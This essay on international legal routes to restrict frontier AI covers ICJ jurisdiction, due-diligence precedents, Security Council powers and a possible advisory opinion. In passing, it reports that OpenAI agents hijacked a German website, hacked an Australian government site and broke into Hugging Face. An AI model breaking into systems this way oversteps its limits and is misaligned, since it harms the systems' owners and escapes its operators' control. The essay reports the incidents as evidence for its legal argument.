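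A general declaration is the most useful form of consent for an AI case because it can cover almost any legal dispute. A state that makes one can sue any other state that has accepted the same obligation, and must appear if one of them sues it, as the ICJ's *Declarations recognizing the jurisdiction of the Court as compulsory* (2022) explains. The United Nations' *Declarations recognizing as compulsory the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* lists 73 states with declarations in force, many of which contain exceptions.

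China and the United States, the two countries that matter most for frontier AI, do not accept the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction. China has no declaration accepting it, according to The World Factbook. The United States made one in 1946 and withdrew it in 1985, after the ICJ agreed to hear a case brought by Nicaragua. The Reagan administration called that dispute an "inherently political problem", according to Congressional Research Service's *The United States and the “World Court”* (2018). The State Department also complained that the United States had never successfully used its declaration to bring another state to court, a statement that *United States Should Accept by a New Declaration the General Compulsory Jurisdiction* called misleading.

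The remaining route is through treaty clauses that let one party sue another at the ICJ. A 2008 study counted more than 80 agreements that exposed the United States to such suits, but an applicant would have to fit an AI claim into a treaty written for some other purpose. Iran tried something similar in 2018, when Trump reimposed sanctions that the Iran nuclear deal had lifted. The deal had no ICJ clause, so Iran sued under a 1955 treaty on friendship and commerce. The Court provisionally accepted jurisdiction but ordered only that the United States allow trade in humanitarian goods and the payments for it. The United States then announced that it would leave the treaty, which prevents later cases under it but does not end one already filed.

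The United States would object to an AI claim of this kind. In a March 2026 filing in South Africa's case against Israel, it warned against using the Genocide Convention as a "gateway for bringing extraneous disputes before the court" (JNS, *Israel not genocidal, US tells International Court of Justice*).

The United Kingdom is a more realistic defendant, since it hosts Google DeepMind and its declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction is still in force. Germany or Japan could rely on that declaration, but Australia and Canada could not, because it excludes disputes with Commonwealth countries. A case against the United Kingdom could not produce a ruling on American companies, because the ICJ generally won't decide a claim that depends on judging a state that has not consented.

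### The duty to prevent cross-border harm

No treaty forbids a state to host frontier AI development. A state bringing a case against the host would have to rely on customary international law, which requires states to prevent activities under their control from causing serious harm in other countries. The standard is due diligence, which means that a state must take the measures reasonably expected of it. A state that has done so is not responsible merely because harm occurs.

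The duty goes back to a dispute over a metal smelter at Trail, British Columbia. Sulphur dioxide from the smelter drifted across the border and damaged crops and forests in Washington State, and Canada and the United States took the matter to arbitration. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may let its territory be used to cause injury by fumes in another, if the consequences are serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. It also set hourly limits on the smelter's emissions, which varied with the season and the weather. AI plaintiffs want a judge to impose roughly similar limits on private companies. But in the Trail case both governments had asked the tribunal to act, and its experts could measure the fumes and the damage.

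The ICJ broadened the principle in its first case, in which the United Kingdom sued Albania over damage to naval ships in the Corfu Channel (Associated Press, *World Court celebrates 80-year anniversary*, 2026). The ships had struck mines in Albanian waters. In 1949 the Court held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. Britain could not prove directly that Albania knew about the mines, but the Court let it rely on inference because a victim has little chance to gather evidence on another state's territory. A government with no access to OpenAI's internal records would also need to rely on inference.

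In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina sued Uruguay over a mill on the river the two countries share. The ICJ said that a state must use all the means at its disposal to keep activities on its territory from significantly damaging another state's environment, and must assess the effects of a risky industrial project before it goes ahead. Uruguay had broken a treaty by failing to notify Argentina properly, but Argentina could not prove that the mill caused unlawful pollution, so the mill stayed open. The Court rejected Argentina's argument that Uruguay should have to prove the mill was safe. The same burden of proof would be a serious problem for anyone trying to stop the training of a model whose dangers nobody can yet demonstrate.

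If the United States consented to a case, the applicant would need to prove that the government knew or should have known of a serious risk, that reasonable precautions were available, and that it failed to take them. After the Hugging Face disclosure, the government could hardly claim ignorance. Proving that the harm was serious is harder. EJIL: Talk!'s *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state* (2026) mentions reports that OpenAI agents hijacked a German website and hacked an Australian government site. Germany and Australia could complain about those incidents, but a hacked website is minor compared with years of damage to farms and forests.

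A case about future catastrophe would have some legal support. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drafted articles on preventing cross-border harm that define risk to include a low probability of disastrous harm. But the articles are not a treaty, and a state normally breaches a duty to prevent harm only once the harm happens, whereas the duty to assess risks arises earlier. In 2015 the ICJ found that Costa Rica had broken the law by building a road along the border with Nicaragua without an environmental assessment, although Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. A similar finding about frontier AI might require a government to study large training runs before allowing them, without forbidding any.

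Whether these duties apply to AI is disputed. The 2001 articles cover only harm through "physical consequences". They would probably cover the release of a virus designed with AI, but would not cover data theft. The United States told the UN in 2021 that it had not found the state practice needed to make due diligence a general legal obligation in cyberspace, and the United Kingdom took much the same view. France, Germany and the Netherlands think the obligation does apply in cyberspace. The ICJ's 2025 advisory opinion on climate change applied due diligence to greenhouse gas emissions, but the harm they cause is still environmental.

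An applicant might also invoke the separate duty to respect another state's sovereignty. In the EJIL: Talk! article, Tsvetelina van Benthem considers a case in which an AI system that a state deployed for its own defence interferes with another country without its operators' knowledge. It is unclear whether a breach requires intent, and governments and scholars still debate whether the duty exists as a rule in its own right. The duty is even harder to apply to the incidents of 2026, because the agents belonged to companies.

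### France's nuclear tests

The ICJ can order provisional measures, which restrain the parties until it decides the case. The applicant must show that the Court probably has jurisdiction, that the rights it claims are plausible and that there is an urgent risk of irreparable harm. The ICJ confirmed in *LaGrand* (2001) that these orders are binding, but states can still disobey them. Russia has continued to attack Ukraine despite an order to stop, and France disobeyed the Court's orders in the *Nuclear Tests* cases, the closest precedent for a lawsuit against a dangerous technology.

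France tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere at Mururoa, a Pacific atoll about 6,000 kilometres east of Australia, in six of the seven years from 1966 to 1972. Australia and New Zealand sued France at the ICJ on 9 May 1973. Australia said that radioactive fallout had reached its territory and asked the Court to forbid any more tests. France maintained that the fallout was negligible. A week after Australia sued, the French ambassador wrote that the Court was "manifestly not competent", and France took no part in the proceedings.

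On 22 June 1973 the ICJ ordered France to avoid nuclear tests that deposited fallout on Australian territory until the case was over. France held a series of tests that July and August. In January 1974 it withdrew from the 1928 treaty on which Australia had based the Court's jurisdiction, and it held another series of tests between June and September.

French officials meanwhile began to announce that the atmospheric tests would end. On 8 June 1974 the president's office said that France would be able to move to underground explosions after that summer's series. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing told a press conference in July that the current round would be the last, and the defence minister said in October that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975. But Australia's attorney-general told the country's Senate that France was "still reserving to itself the right to carry out atmospheric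 nuclear tests".

In *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)*, the ICJ (1974) held that a state's public statement can create a legal obligation if the state intends to be bound, even if no other state accepts the promise or gives anything in return. It found that intention in the French statements taken together, above all the president's, and said that France could not reconsider at will. Because Australia had wanted the tests to stop and France now had a duty to stop them, the Court found by nine votes to six that there was nothing left to decide, and it never ruled on whether the tests were lawful.

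It is hard to judge how much the lawsuit itself did to end France's atmospheric tests. France never resumed them, but Judge Isaac Forster, who voted with the majority, thought the move underground was a technical step due anyway. *Word Made Law* suggests that France might well have ignored an unfavorable ruling. It adds that even under the *Trail Smelter* principle, the applicants might not have proved an injury caused by France alone. A state harmed by AI could have the same trouble if developers in several countries had released similar systems.

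### When a public pledge binds a government

The 1974 ruling offers a quick way to create a binding limit. A president could announce that the United States will allow no training run above a certain size before a certain date, and the announcement could bind the country under international law without a treaty, a Senate vote or a matching promise from China.

No government has clearly made such a pledge about frontier AI. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, he said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, as Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports. He did not say what China would do or stop doing, and the ICJ has said judges should interpret statements restrictively when they limit a state's freedom of action. Trump's description of the White House Accord as "morally binding" suggests that he did not intend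 a legal obligation. This rule does not cover the companies' promises, because it concerns states.

The wording of a pledge also matters. When France announced new underground tests in 1995, New Zealand tried to reopen its case. The ICJ refused because the 1974 judgment concerned only atmospheric tests. Similarly, a government that pledged not to allow training runs above a given compute threshold could still let its companies improve their models in other ways. Even if a pledge were clear, other states could ask the ICJ to enforce it only if the government that made it had also accepted the court's jurisdiction.

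### The Marshall Islands cases

On 24 April 2014, according to Fietta's *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases*, the Marshall Islands filed applications at the ICJ against nine nuclear-armed states. It accused them of failing to negotiate on nuclear disarmament, the same complaint it took to an American court. Only the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance, and none of the other six agreed to be sued. The Marshall Islands wanted the Court to declare a breach and order compliance within a year, according to ILA Reporter's *Nuclear Disarmament Reappears at the International Court of Justice* (2017).

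In October 2016 the ICJ dismissed the three remaining cases because it found that the parties had no legal dispute when the Marshall Islands sued. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, the vote was nine to seven in two of the cases and eight to eight in the case against Britain, which the president's casting vote decided.

In the British case, *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016), the ICJ reasoned that a dispute exists only if the defendant was aware, or could not have been unaware, that the applicant opposed its position. In 2013 the Marshall Islands had urged all nuclear powers to do more, but had not accused any of them of breaking the law. At a conference in Mexico in February 2014, it said that nuclear states were failing to meet their legal obligations, but Britain did not attend and the statement did not mention any specific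 British conduct. The court also found that votes on UN resolutions were not enough to establish a dispute, and that the lawsuit itself could not create one.

Vice-President Abdulqawi Yusuf objected that the majority had added awareness as a requirement. Alberto Alvarez-Jimenez, a law lecturer, went further in *A Recent Nuclear Weapons Fiasco by the International Court of Justice*, accusing the Court of bowing to the nuclear powers and linking the ruling to its reluctance in 1974.

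A government considering an AI case could avoid this problem fairly easily by writing to the other government, naming the legal duty and the conduct that breaches it, and waiting for an answer. General speeches at the UN about the dangers of AI would not be enough. But the letter would also give the other state time to withdraw its consent. In 2017 the United Kingdom changed its declaration to require six months' notice of any claim and to exclude most disputes about nuclear weapons. It could exclude disputes about AI in the same way.

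### Enforcement and the American veto

An ICJ judgment is final and binds the parties, but the Court cannot enforce it. Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, the winning state can ask the Security Council to act. A decision needs nine votes from the Council's fifteen members, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it.

Nicaragua sued the United States at the ICJ in 1984 for supporting the Contra rebels and mining its harbours. It argued that the court had jurisdiction under the two countries' declarations of 1929 and 1946 (ICJ, 1984). The United States stopped taking part after losing on jurisdiction. In June 1986 the court ruled that the United States had broken international law and owed compensation. Eleven members of the Security Council then voted for a resolution calling for compliance, but the United States vetoed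 it. Nicaragua dropped its claim for compensation in 1991, after a change of government.

States often obey judgments against them. Nigeria, for example, handed the Bakassi peninsula to Cameroon after losing a border case in 2002. But a government that regards frontier AI as vital to its security is less likely to comply, and the United States and China could each veto any Security Council resolution to enforce a judgment.

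In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that an ICJ judgment on the rights of Mexican prisoners was not enforceable in American courts without further legislation. A judgment requiring the United States to restrain OpenAI would probably also need an act of Congress before those courts could enforce it.

### The Security Council's own powers

The Security Council can act without a lawsuit. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it can declare something a threat to international peace and impose measures that every UN member must carry out, including members that voted against them or had no vote. No other international body has such broad power to bind states to specific measures they have not agreed to.

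The Council usually directs these measures at a particular country or conflict, but Resolution 1540 of 2004 applies to all states. It requires them to pass and enforce laws that prohibit private groups and individuals from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control exports of related materials. A committee of the Council monitors states' progress. The duties applied even to states that had never joined the relevant weapons treaties, and some governments complained that the Council's fifteen members were legislating for everyone else.

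A resolution on frontier AI could follow the same pattern by requiring every state to license training runs above a compute threshold and to punish companies that trained without a licence. This would reach developers in every UN member state and remove the excuse that foreign competitors would carry on. However, the Council's committee would depend heavily on what governments reported, and a licensing system that the United States or China enforced weakly would not restrain the leading companies. Either country could also veto the resolution.

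So far the Council has done no more than discuss AI. It first met on the risks in 2023, when China warned that the technology must not become a "runaway horse", according to Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, chaired another meeting in 2024.

On 23 September 2026 Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council. Altman said that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions and called for international cooperation. Amodei warned of "a risk to humanity as a whole". He proposed agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better verification, and international reporting of serious incidents. None of these proposals would cap training. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific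 panel on AI, told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent".

The governments remained divided. France wanted an international framework, and China's ambassador called for stronger regulation and emergency response mechanisms. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed a global regulator and wanted countries to build their own institutions and share best practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

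Amodei's proposal on biological weapons probably has the best chance of becoming a binding resolution. Resolution 1540 already requires states to keep such weapons from private groups, so the Council could also require them to make AI developers test for that danger and block it. The United States could accept this without accepting a global regulator. Such a resolution might delay the release of some models, but a company whose safeguards worked could keep training more capable ones.

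## Advisory opinions of the International Court of Justice

If the UN General Assembly asks for an advisory opinion, the ICJ can set out every state's duties on a subject without any state's consent. A government that cannot sue the United States or China there may therefore still be able to learn what the Court thinks the law requires of those countries. Advisory opinions are not binding, so their effect depends on what governments, judges and negotiators do with them.

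### Who may ask, and what they may ask

Only five UN organs and 16 UN agencies may request an advisory opinion, according to the ICJ's *Questions & Answers about the advisory procedure*, and the General Assembly has requested about 60% of the opinions given. The agencies include the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, which both work on AI, but an agency can ask only about legal questions within its own field. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?* reports that the Human Rights Council adopted a resolution on AI without a vote on 6 October 2026. The Council cannot request an opinion itself and would have to persuade the General Assembly to request one.

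The General Assembly is the obvious route for a request about AI because no state has a veto there. In practice, a simple majority has been enough to request an opinion, and abstentions don't count. The Assembly's 1994 request about nuclear weapons passed by 78 votes to 43, with 38 abstentions, over the opposition of the United States, Russia, Britain and France. Opponents of an AI request could argue that it is an "important question", which requires a two-thirds majority under the UN Charter.

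AI is clearly within the General Assembly's remit. In March 2024 it adopted a US-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and in July it adopted one sponsored by China on helping developing countries build AI capacity, according to *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution*.

The sponsors write the question into the resolution, and its wording affects how useful the Court's answer is. In 2008, at Serbia's urging, the General Assembly asked whether Kosovo's declaration of independence was lawful. The Court replied in 2010 that no rule of international law prohibited the declaration, but did not decide whether Kosovo had become a state. Serbia might have received a more useful answer if it had asked about statehood directly.

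### How the Court prepares its answer

The ICJ's *Request for Advisory Opinion* (2023) explains the procedure. The Court's registrar notifies every state of the request. Within days, the judges decide which states and international organisations can probably provide useful information, and they set deadlines for written statements from them. The Court may then allow a second round, in which those that filed statements comment on one another's. These documents stay confidential during the written stage, and the Court can publish them when the hearings begin. After the hearings, which are normally public, the judges deliberate and read out the opinion in open court.

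Nongovernmental organisations may submit documents, but these don't become part of the case file. The Court keeps them at its building, the Peace Palace, where governments can consult and cite them. Companies have no role in the procedure, so OpenAI or Anthropic would need a government to present the company's evidence. This is a weakness in a case about frontier AI, because the developers hold most of the evidence about what their models can do.

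### What the opinion is worth

An advisory opinion can explain binding duties that states already have, though it creates no new ones. A government that ignores the opinion may therefore be breaking the law. Other courts also take the opinions seriously. In 2019 the ICJ advised that Britain had unlawfully separated the Chagos Islands from Mauritius. When Mauritius later brought a maritime case against the Maldives, the Maldives argued that the opinion had not settled who owned the islands, because it was not binding. A chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea rejected that argument in 2021 and treated the islands as belonging to Mauritius.

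States can also agree in advance to obey an opinion. Under a 1946 convention on the UN's privileges and immunities, the Court's opinion is decisive in a dispute between the UN and a member state. An AI treaty could include a similar clause.

### Political questions and missing consent

The ICJ has no equivalent of the American political-question doctrine. It asks whether it can answer a question by applying law. In *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the Court held that a question can be legal even if it has political aspects, and that neither the motives behind a request nor the political effects of an answer affect its jurisdiction. OpenAI's argument in *Hunt*, that AI safety involves policy choices and value judgments, would therefore not be enough to keep the subject out of the ICJ. American federal courts are much more cautious. *ICJ's New Role*, in the UC Davis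 Journal of International Law & Policy, contrasts the ICJ with the US Supreme Court, which nobody can ask for an advisory opinion.

Under its Statute, the Court "may" give an opinion, so it can decline even when it has jurisdiction. The judges have said they would need "compelling reasons" to decline, and as of 1996 they had never used this discretion to refuse.

A more serious objection is that a request can get around the rule that no state has to go to court without its consent. The ICJ's predecessor, the Permanent Court of International Justice, accepted this objection in the 1923 *Eastern Carelia* case. Finland claimed that Soviet Russia had broken a promise of autonomy for Eastern Carelia, a region on their border. The League of Nations asked the Court for an opinion, but Russia was not a member of the League and refused to take part. The Court declined because answering would have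 amounted to deciding the dispute, and because it could not establish the facts without Russia.

The ICJ has treated *Eastern Carelia* as a narrow exception. UN members have accepted the Charter and the Statute, which give the Court the power to issue opinions, whereas Russia had accepted nothing comparable. In December 2003 the General Assembly asked about the wall Israel was building in the occupied Palestinian territory. Israel objected that the question concerned its dispute with the Palestinians and that it had not consented. In July 2004 the Court answered that the question also concerned the UN, which had a long-standing responsibility for Palestine, so an opinion would not evade the rule on consent. It found by 14 votes to one that the wall was unlawful, but Israel continued building it.

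The dissenter, Thomas Buergenthal, thought the Court should have declined to give an opinion because it lacked the facts. According to the legal journal JUSTICE, he objected that the judges had not examined the evidence on Israel's security needs and its right of self-defence. The majority thought UN reports gave them enough information.

A general question about what states must do to control frontier AI would probably survive both objections. If the Assembly asked whether the United States broke the law when OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website, the request would look much more like a lawsuit presented as a request for advice. The judges would also need the company's records, which no UN report could replace.

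### The nuclear weapons opinion of 1996

Doctors' and lawyers' groups campaigned for an opinion on nuclear weapons and first succeeded at the World Health Organization (WHO). In May 1993 its assembly asked the Court whether using nuclear weapons in war would breach a state's obligations, given their effects on health and the environment. The Court refused to answer, by 11 votes to three. It reasoned that the WHO deals with the health effects of nuclear weapons, which are the same whether or not their use is lawful. *The International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion in the Nuclear Weapons Cases* calls the refusal correct and notes that the United States had argued for it. A request from UNESCO or the International Telecommunication Union could fail in the same way if it asked whether building an AI system is lawful.

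By then the General Assembly, whose powers are much wider, had asked whether international law ever permitted a state to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. The Court agreed to answer, with one judge dissenting.

The Court first looked for a rule specifically about nuclear weapons. It found none that authorised their use, but decided that states did not need one, because international law makes particular weapons illegal by prohibiting them. By 11 votes to three, it found no universal prohibition. States had signed treaties on testing, possessing and stationing nuclear weapons, which the judges thought might foreshadow a ban on use but did not amount to one. Every year a large majority in the General Assembly called for a convention against using the weapons, but this did not create a customary ban because the nuclear powers and their allies still relied on deterrence.

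The judges then applied the general law of war, which forbids attacks on civilians and weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. They concluded that using nuclear weapons would "generally" be unlawful, but that they could not say whether it would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this conclusion (one of the 15 seats was empty), and President Mohammed Bedjaoui decided it with his casting vote.

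The tie makes the Court look more evenly divided on the legality of nuclear weapons than it was. Three of the seven judges who voted against the paragraph, Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry and Koroma, had also voted against the finding that no universal prohibition existed. They thought the paragraph too lenient, so ten of the 14 judges considered nuclear weapons at least generally unlawful. *Notes on a Misunderstood Decision* (Weiss, 1997) called the opinion "near perfect", though Weiss was hardly neutral, since he had been counsel for Malaysia in the case. Disarmament campaigners still cite the word "generally", while governments that rely on nuclear deterrence can cite the exception.

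Finally, the judges stated unanimously that there is an obligation to negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith and bring the negotiations to a conclusion, although the Assembly had not asked about this. The Court took the duty from the disarmament article of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but went beyond its text by requiring a result.

Since 1996 the Assembly has repeatedly called on states to fulfil this duty, but the nuclear powers have never opened negotiations on complete disarmament. The Marshall Islands based its 2014 lawsuits on the same duty but lost them on other grounds. Some people have used the opinion in national courts. In 1999 a Scottish judge acquitted three women who had taken equipment from a laboratory serving Britain's nuclear submarines and thrown it into a loch. They had argued that the submarines' missiles were illegal. Scotland's highest criminal court rejected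 that reasoning in 2001. PNND (2026), a network of legislators working on disarmament, reports that campaigners marked the opinion's thirtieth anniversary by discussing new cases, including cases at the ICJ.

The part of the nuclear weapons opinion most relevant to AI is the Court's refusal to find a ban that states had not agreed on, even though the judges had no doubt that these weapons could devastate the planet. The Court would therefore be very unlikely to find that existing law forbids training a powerful AI model.

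### The climate opinion of 2025

The climate request began as a campaign by law students from Pacific islands, who first lobbied their own governments and then others outside the region (Northeastern University School of Law, *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, 2026). Vanuatu announced in September 2021 that it would seek an opinion, and the Assembly adopted the request without a vote on 29 March 2023. A record 98 states and 13 international organisations took part in the proceedings (Burri, *The ICJ's Opinion on Climate Change*, 2025).

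The General Assembly asked what obligations states have to protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions, and what legal consequences follow if they cause significant harm. It did not ask whether anything was "permitted". On 23 July 2025 the Court answered unanimously that states must protect the climate and are legally responsible if they fail to meet that duty.

In its 2025 climate opinion, the International Court of Justice held that the customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment also protects the climate and applies to every state, whether or not it has joined the climate treaties. The judges rejected several governments' argument that those treaties contained all their climate obligations, as Foster (2025) explains in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*. The United States, which left the Paris Agreement in January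 2026, therefore still has the customary duty.

The standard is due diligence. According to the Court, a state must consider how likely and how serious the possible harm is, including harm in the distant future, and do more as either increases. It must also consider the combined effect of many activities, even if each is insignificant alone. A richer state with better technology has to do more than a poor one.

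Companies produce most emissions, so much of the opinion concerns what governments must make them do. Foster calls the duty to regulate private actors the "golden thread" of the opinion. A state may be responsible if it fails to pass the laws needed to limit emissions by companies under its jurisdiction, and it must also monitor the companies and enforce those laws. Licensing or subsidising fossil fuel production can itself breach a state's obligations. The Court added that states owe these duties to all other states, so a state that has not suffered special harm can still hold another responsible.

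The Court interpreted the Paris Agreement more strictly than many governments had expected. Each party chooses its own national climate plan, but the judges said that the plan must represent the state's highest possible ambition and that the plans together must be capable of keeping warming to 1.5°C. The judges could say this because governments had already agreed on the temperature goal, and a large body of science connected it to emissions.

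Sourgens, a professor of energy law, points out that the Court did not find any particular state or conduct unlawful. It left those findings to later cases, in which claimants would have to prove that a state's failures caused their losses. The Policy Center for the New South's *Law as Provocation* (2026) argues that the opinion cannot compel states to comply, because power among them is too unequal.

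Other critics fear that the Court's reasoning will spread beyond climate. Climate Skeptic's *The International Court of Justice Climate Liability Ruling Sets a Worrying Precedent* warns that judges could apply the same argument to pandemics and bind states that had deliberately stayed out of the relevant treaties. People seeking limits on frontier AI would hope for a similar extension. The main doubt is whether the Court would extend an environmental duty to software, which it did not have to decide in the climate opinion.

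### The vote of 20 May 2026

Vanuatu and its allies then asked the General Assembly to endorse the opinion. On 20 May 2026 the Assembly did so by 141 votes to eight, with 28 abstentions, according to IISD (2026), a research institute that follows UN negotiations. The United States voted against, along with Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Yemen.

The resolution, like the opinion, is not binding. It calls on all states to comply with their obligations, asks the Secretary-General for a report in 2027 on how to advance compliance, and puts the subject back on the Assembly's agenda in 2028.

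The American delegate said that the resolution "improperly treats the Court's opinion as irrefutably authoritative". She objected that it told states to comply with "so-called obligations" drawn from non-binding conclusions on which governments disagree. She also said that such a broad legal rule would interfere with each state's right to manage its energy policy. Saudi Arabia argued that an advisory opinion does not require implementation or supervision (UN Transcripts, *General Assembly*, 2026). Kuwait unsuccessfully proposed deleting the paragraph on follow-up.

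The United States is right that the Court cannot create obligations by giving advice. But that doesn't mean the Court misread the law, and customary law binds a state even if it dislikes the judges' description of it. A state that has consistently objected to a customary rule since the rule began to form can sometimes be exempt. The United States would very probably make the same argument about an opinion on AI, citing technology policy instead of energy policy.

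The vote also shows that support can weaken once the Court has answered a request. No state insisted on a vote in 2023. Three years later, the text went through 11 rounds of consultations and still divided the Assembly, partly because developing countries wanted it to say more about the money that richer states owed them. China co-sponsored an amendment on that point.

### A possible question on frontier AI

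As of early December 2026, no state or organisation appears to have publicly proposed an advisory opinion on frontier AI. Advocates of international limits mostly talk about treaties. More than 200 public figures have called for "red lines" on AI. Under their plan, as summarised in Datamation's *Over 200 Leaders Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis*, governments would define the lines, scientists would develop standards for checking them, and negotiators would eventually write a binding treaty.

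*How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) calls for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI in response to technology executives' warnings. Harold Hongju Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, belongs to a group of experts that has published statements on how existing law applies to cyber operations. The group plans to address AI, according to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*. Governments could cite any statement the group makes on AI to the ICJ, though it would have no official standing of its own.

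Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, thinks that most of the necessary law already exists. In an interview with Баласян (2026), in *«Я не думаю, что ИИ способен уничтожить человечество сам по себе»*, he said that the task is to connect existing obligations, such as those in human rights and environmental law, to AI. An advisory opinion could do exactly that. Modelled on the climate request, the question might read:

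- (a) What are the obligations of states under international law to prevent serious harm to other states, and to people everywhere, from the development and use of the most capable general-purpose AI models by companies under their jurisdiction?
- (b) Do these obligations require a state to assess, license or stop the training and internal testing of such models before harm occurs?
- (c) What are the legal consequences for a state that fails to meet these obligations and thereby causes significant harm?

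The Court could answer much of part (a) from the customary duty to prevent cross-border harm and from what it said about private companies in its climate opinion. As in a lawsuit between states, the hard question is whether the duty covers harm that is not physical, such as data theft. The Court could settle the governments' disagreement on that point for most practical purposes, or leave it open, as it did with self-defence in 1996.

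Human rights law would partly help with part (a). States must protect the lives of people under their jurisdiction, including from private companies. It is less clear what the United States owes a person in Kenya whose life is endangered by a model trained in Texas.

The governments requesting the opinion would also have to show that the danger is foreseeable. They could cite the incidents of 2026, the companies' own warnings, and a September statement by the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, that frontier AI may threaten humanity's existence, reported in РАПСИ's *ООН* (2026). The Court bases the required care on both the probability and the seriousness of the possible harm, so a government could have to do a great deal to prevent even a small chance of extinction. But the judges would want evidence that the chance is real. In the climate case they had reports from the UN's climate panel,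 whose conclusions governments had approved line by line, and there is no equally settled evidence on frontier AI.

On part (b), existing law offers reasonable support for assessment, which the Court required in *Pulp Mills* and again in the case about Costa Rica's road. Licensing has weaker support, mainly in the International Law Commission's non-binding articles of 2001, under which states should require prior authorisation for hazardous activities. The Court might say that a government cannot exercise due diligence over training runs it knows nothing about. Even that modest conclusion would set a standard that American federal law does not currently meet.

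The Court could not say when training has to stop. No treaty sets a compute threshold for dangerous training comparable to the Paris Agreement's temperature goal, and the states that host the leading developers plainly do not believe that the law forbids further training. The judges might say that a state must halt a particular run if it knows that the run will probably cause serious harm abroad and has no other way to prevent that harm. Whether any actual run meets those conditions is a question of fact that an advisory opinion would leave to each government.

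Part (c) is easier in principle. A state that breaks an international obligation must stop and repair the damage it caused. An intrusion by an AI agent may leave records that link it to one developer. Blame would then be easier to assign than for a flood, where it has to be divided among two hundred countries. But compensation is of little use if a catastrophe kills everyone who could claim it.

Asking also carries a risk. If the judges found that no rule restricts frontier AI development, companies and their governments would quote that finding for decades. The sponsors could reduce the risk by asking what states must do, as Vanuatu did, and not asking whether building superintelligence is lawful. They might also drop the word "stop" from part (b), since an explicit "no" from the court would hurt them more than no answer on that point.

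They would also need votes, and many governments have other worries about AI. Goldberg, in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, discusses how developed and developing countries differ in their views of AI's dangers. Gill himself names growing inequality as the greatest risk. A request meant to restrain frontier AI could easily acquire paragraphs about access to chips and models, just as finance entered the climate debate. The Court might then advise that rich states must share the technology as well as control it.

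### Would the answer come in time?

The climate opinion took almost 28 months from the request. The Court can work faster, especially on narrower questions.

| Subject | Request | Opinion | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's wall | 8 December 2003 | 9 July 2004 | 7 months |
| Israel's duties toward UN agencies and other organisations | 19 December 2024 | 22 October 2025 | 10 months |
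| Nuclear weapons | 15 December 1994 | 8 July 1996 | 19 months |
| Kosovo | 8 October 2008 | 22 July 2010 | 21 months |
| Climate change | 29 March 2023 | 23 July 2025 | 28 months |

The Assembly asked its climate question two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, a model that people mostly used by typing questions into a chat window. Six days before the judges delivered their opinion, OpenAI launched an agent that could operate a computer by itself. A year later, the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. If the Assembly requested an opinion on AI in December 2026 and the Court again took about 28 months, the answer would arrive in April 2029. Before making the request, governments might need a year or more to agree on the question, as Vanuatu did.

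The sponsors could ask for priority. In its 2024 request about Israel, the Assembly asked for an answer "with the utmost urgency" (UN, 2024) and got it in ten months. At that speed, an AI opinion could arrive in October 2027. However, the Associated Press reported in April 2026 that the Court was busier than ever, and a hundred governments would want to be heard.

An opinion could be relevant even if the Court took a long time to deliver it. The duty to take more care as a danger grows doesn't depend on the model, so it would also apply to systems built after the General Assembly requested the opinion. The evidence would become outdated much faster, and by the hearings the written statements might describe models that developers had already retired. Still, governments would have to put in writing what they think the law requires of a state that hosts frontier developers. Few have done so,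 and customary law develops partly from such statements.

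## Expert advisory bodies and how their findings can become binding

Several expert bodies are trying to supply the settled evidence on frontier AI that a court would need. Their findings, like the ICJ's advisory opinions, are not binding, but governments can agree in advance, in a treaty or statute, on what must happen when experts report a particular fact.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

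The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, without a vote. The founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), gives the panel 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The panel summarises existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in an annual report, and can add shorter briefs. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can describe a danger but has little room to recommend a limit. Its mandate excludes military AI.

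The Secretary-General chooses candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them to the panel. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the first 40 members, picked from more than 2,600 candidates, by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The Inquirer reported that an American delegate criticised the "nontransparent way" the UN chose the members and said that her government would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies". The panel has no authority over AI, but the same objection would apply with more force to a treaty that gave such a panel a role in setting limits.

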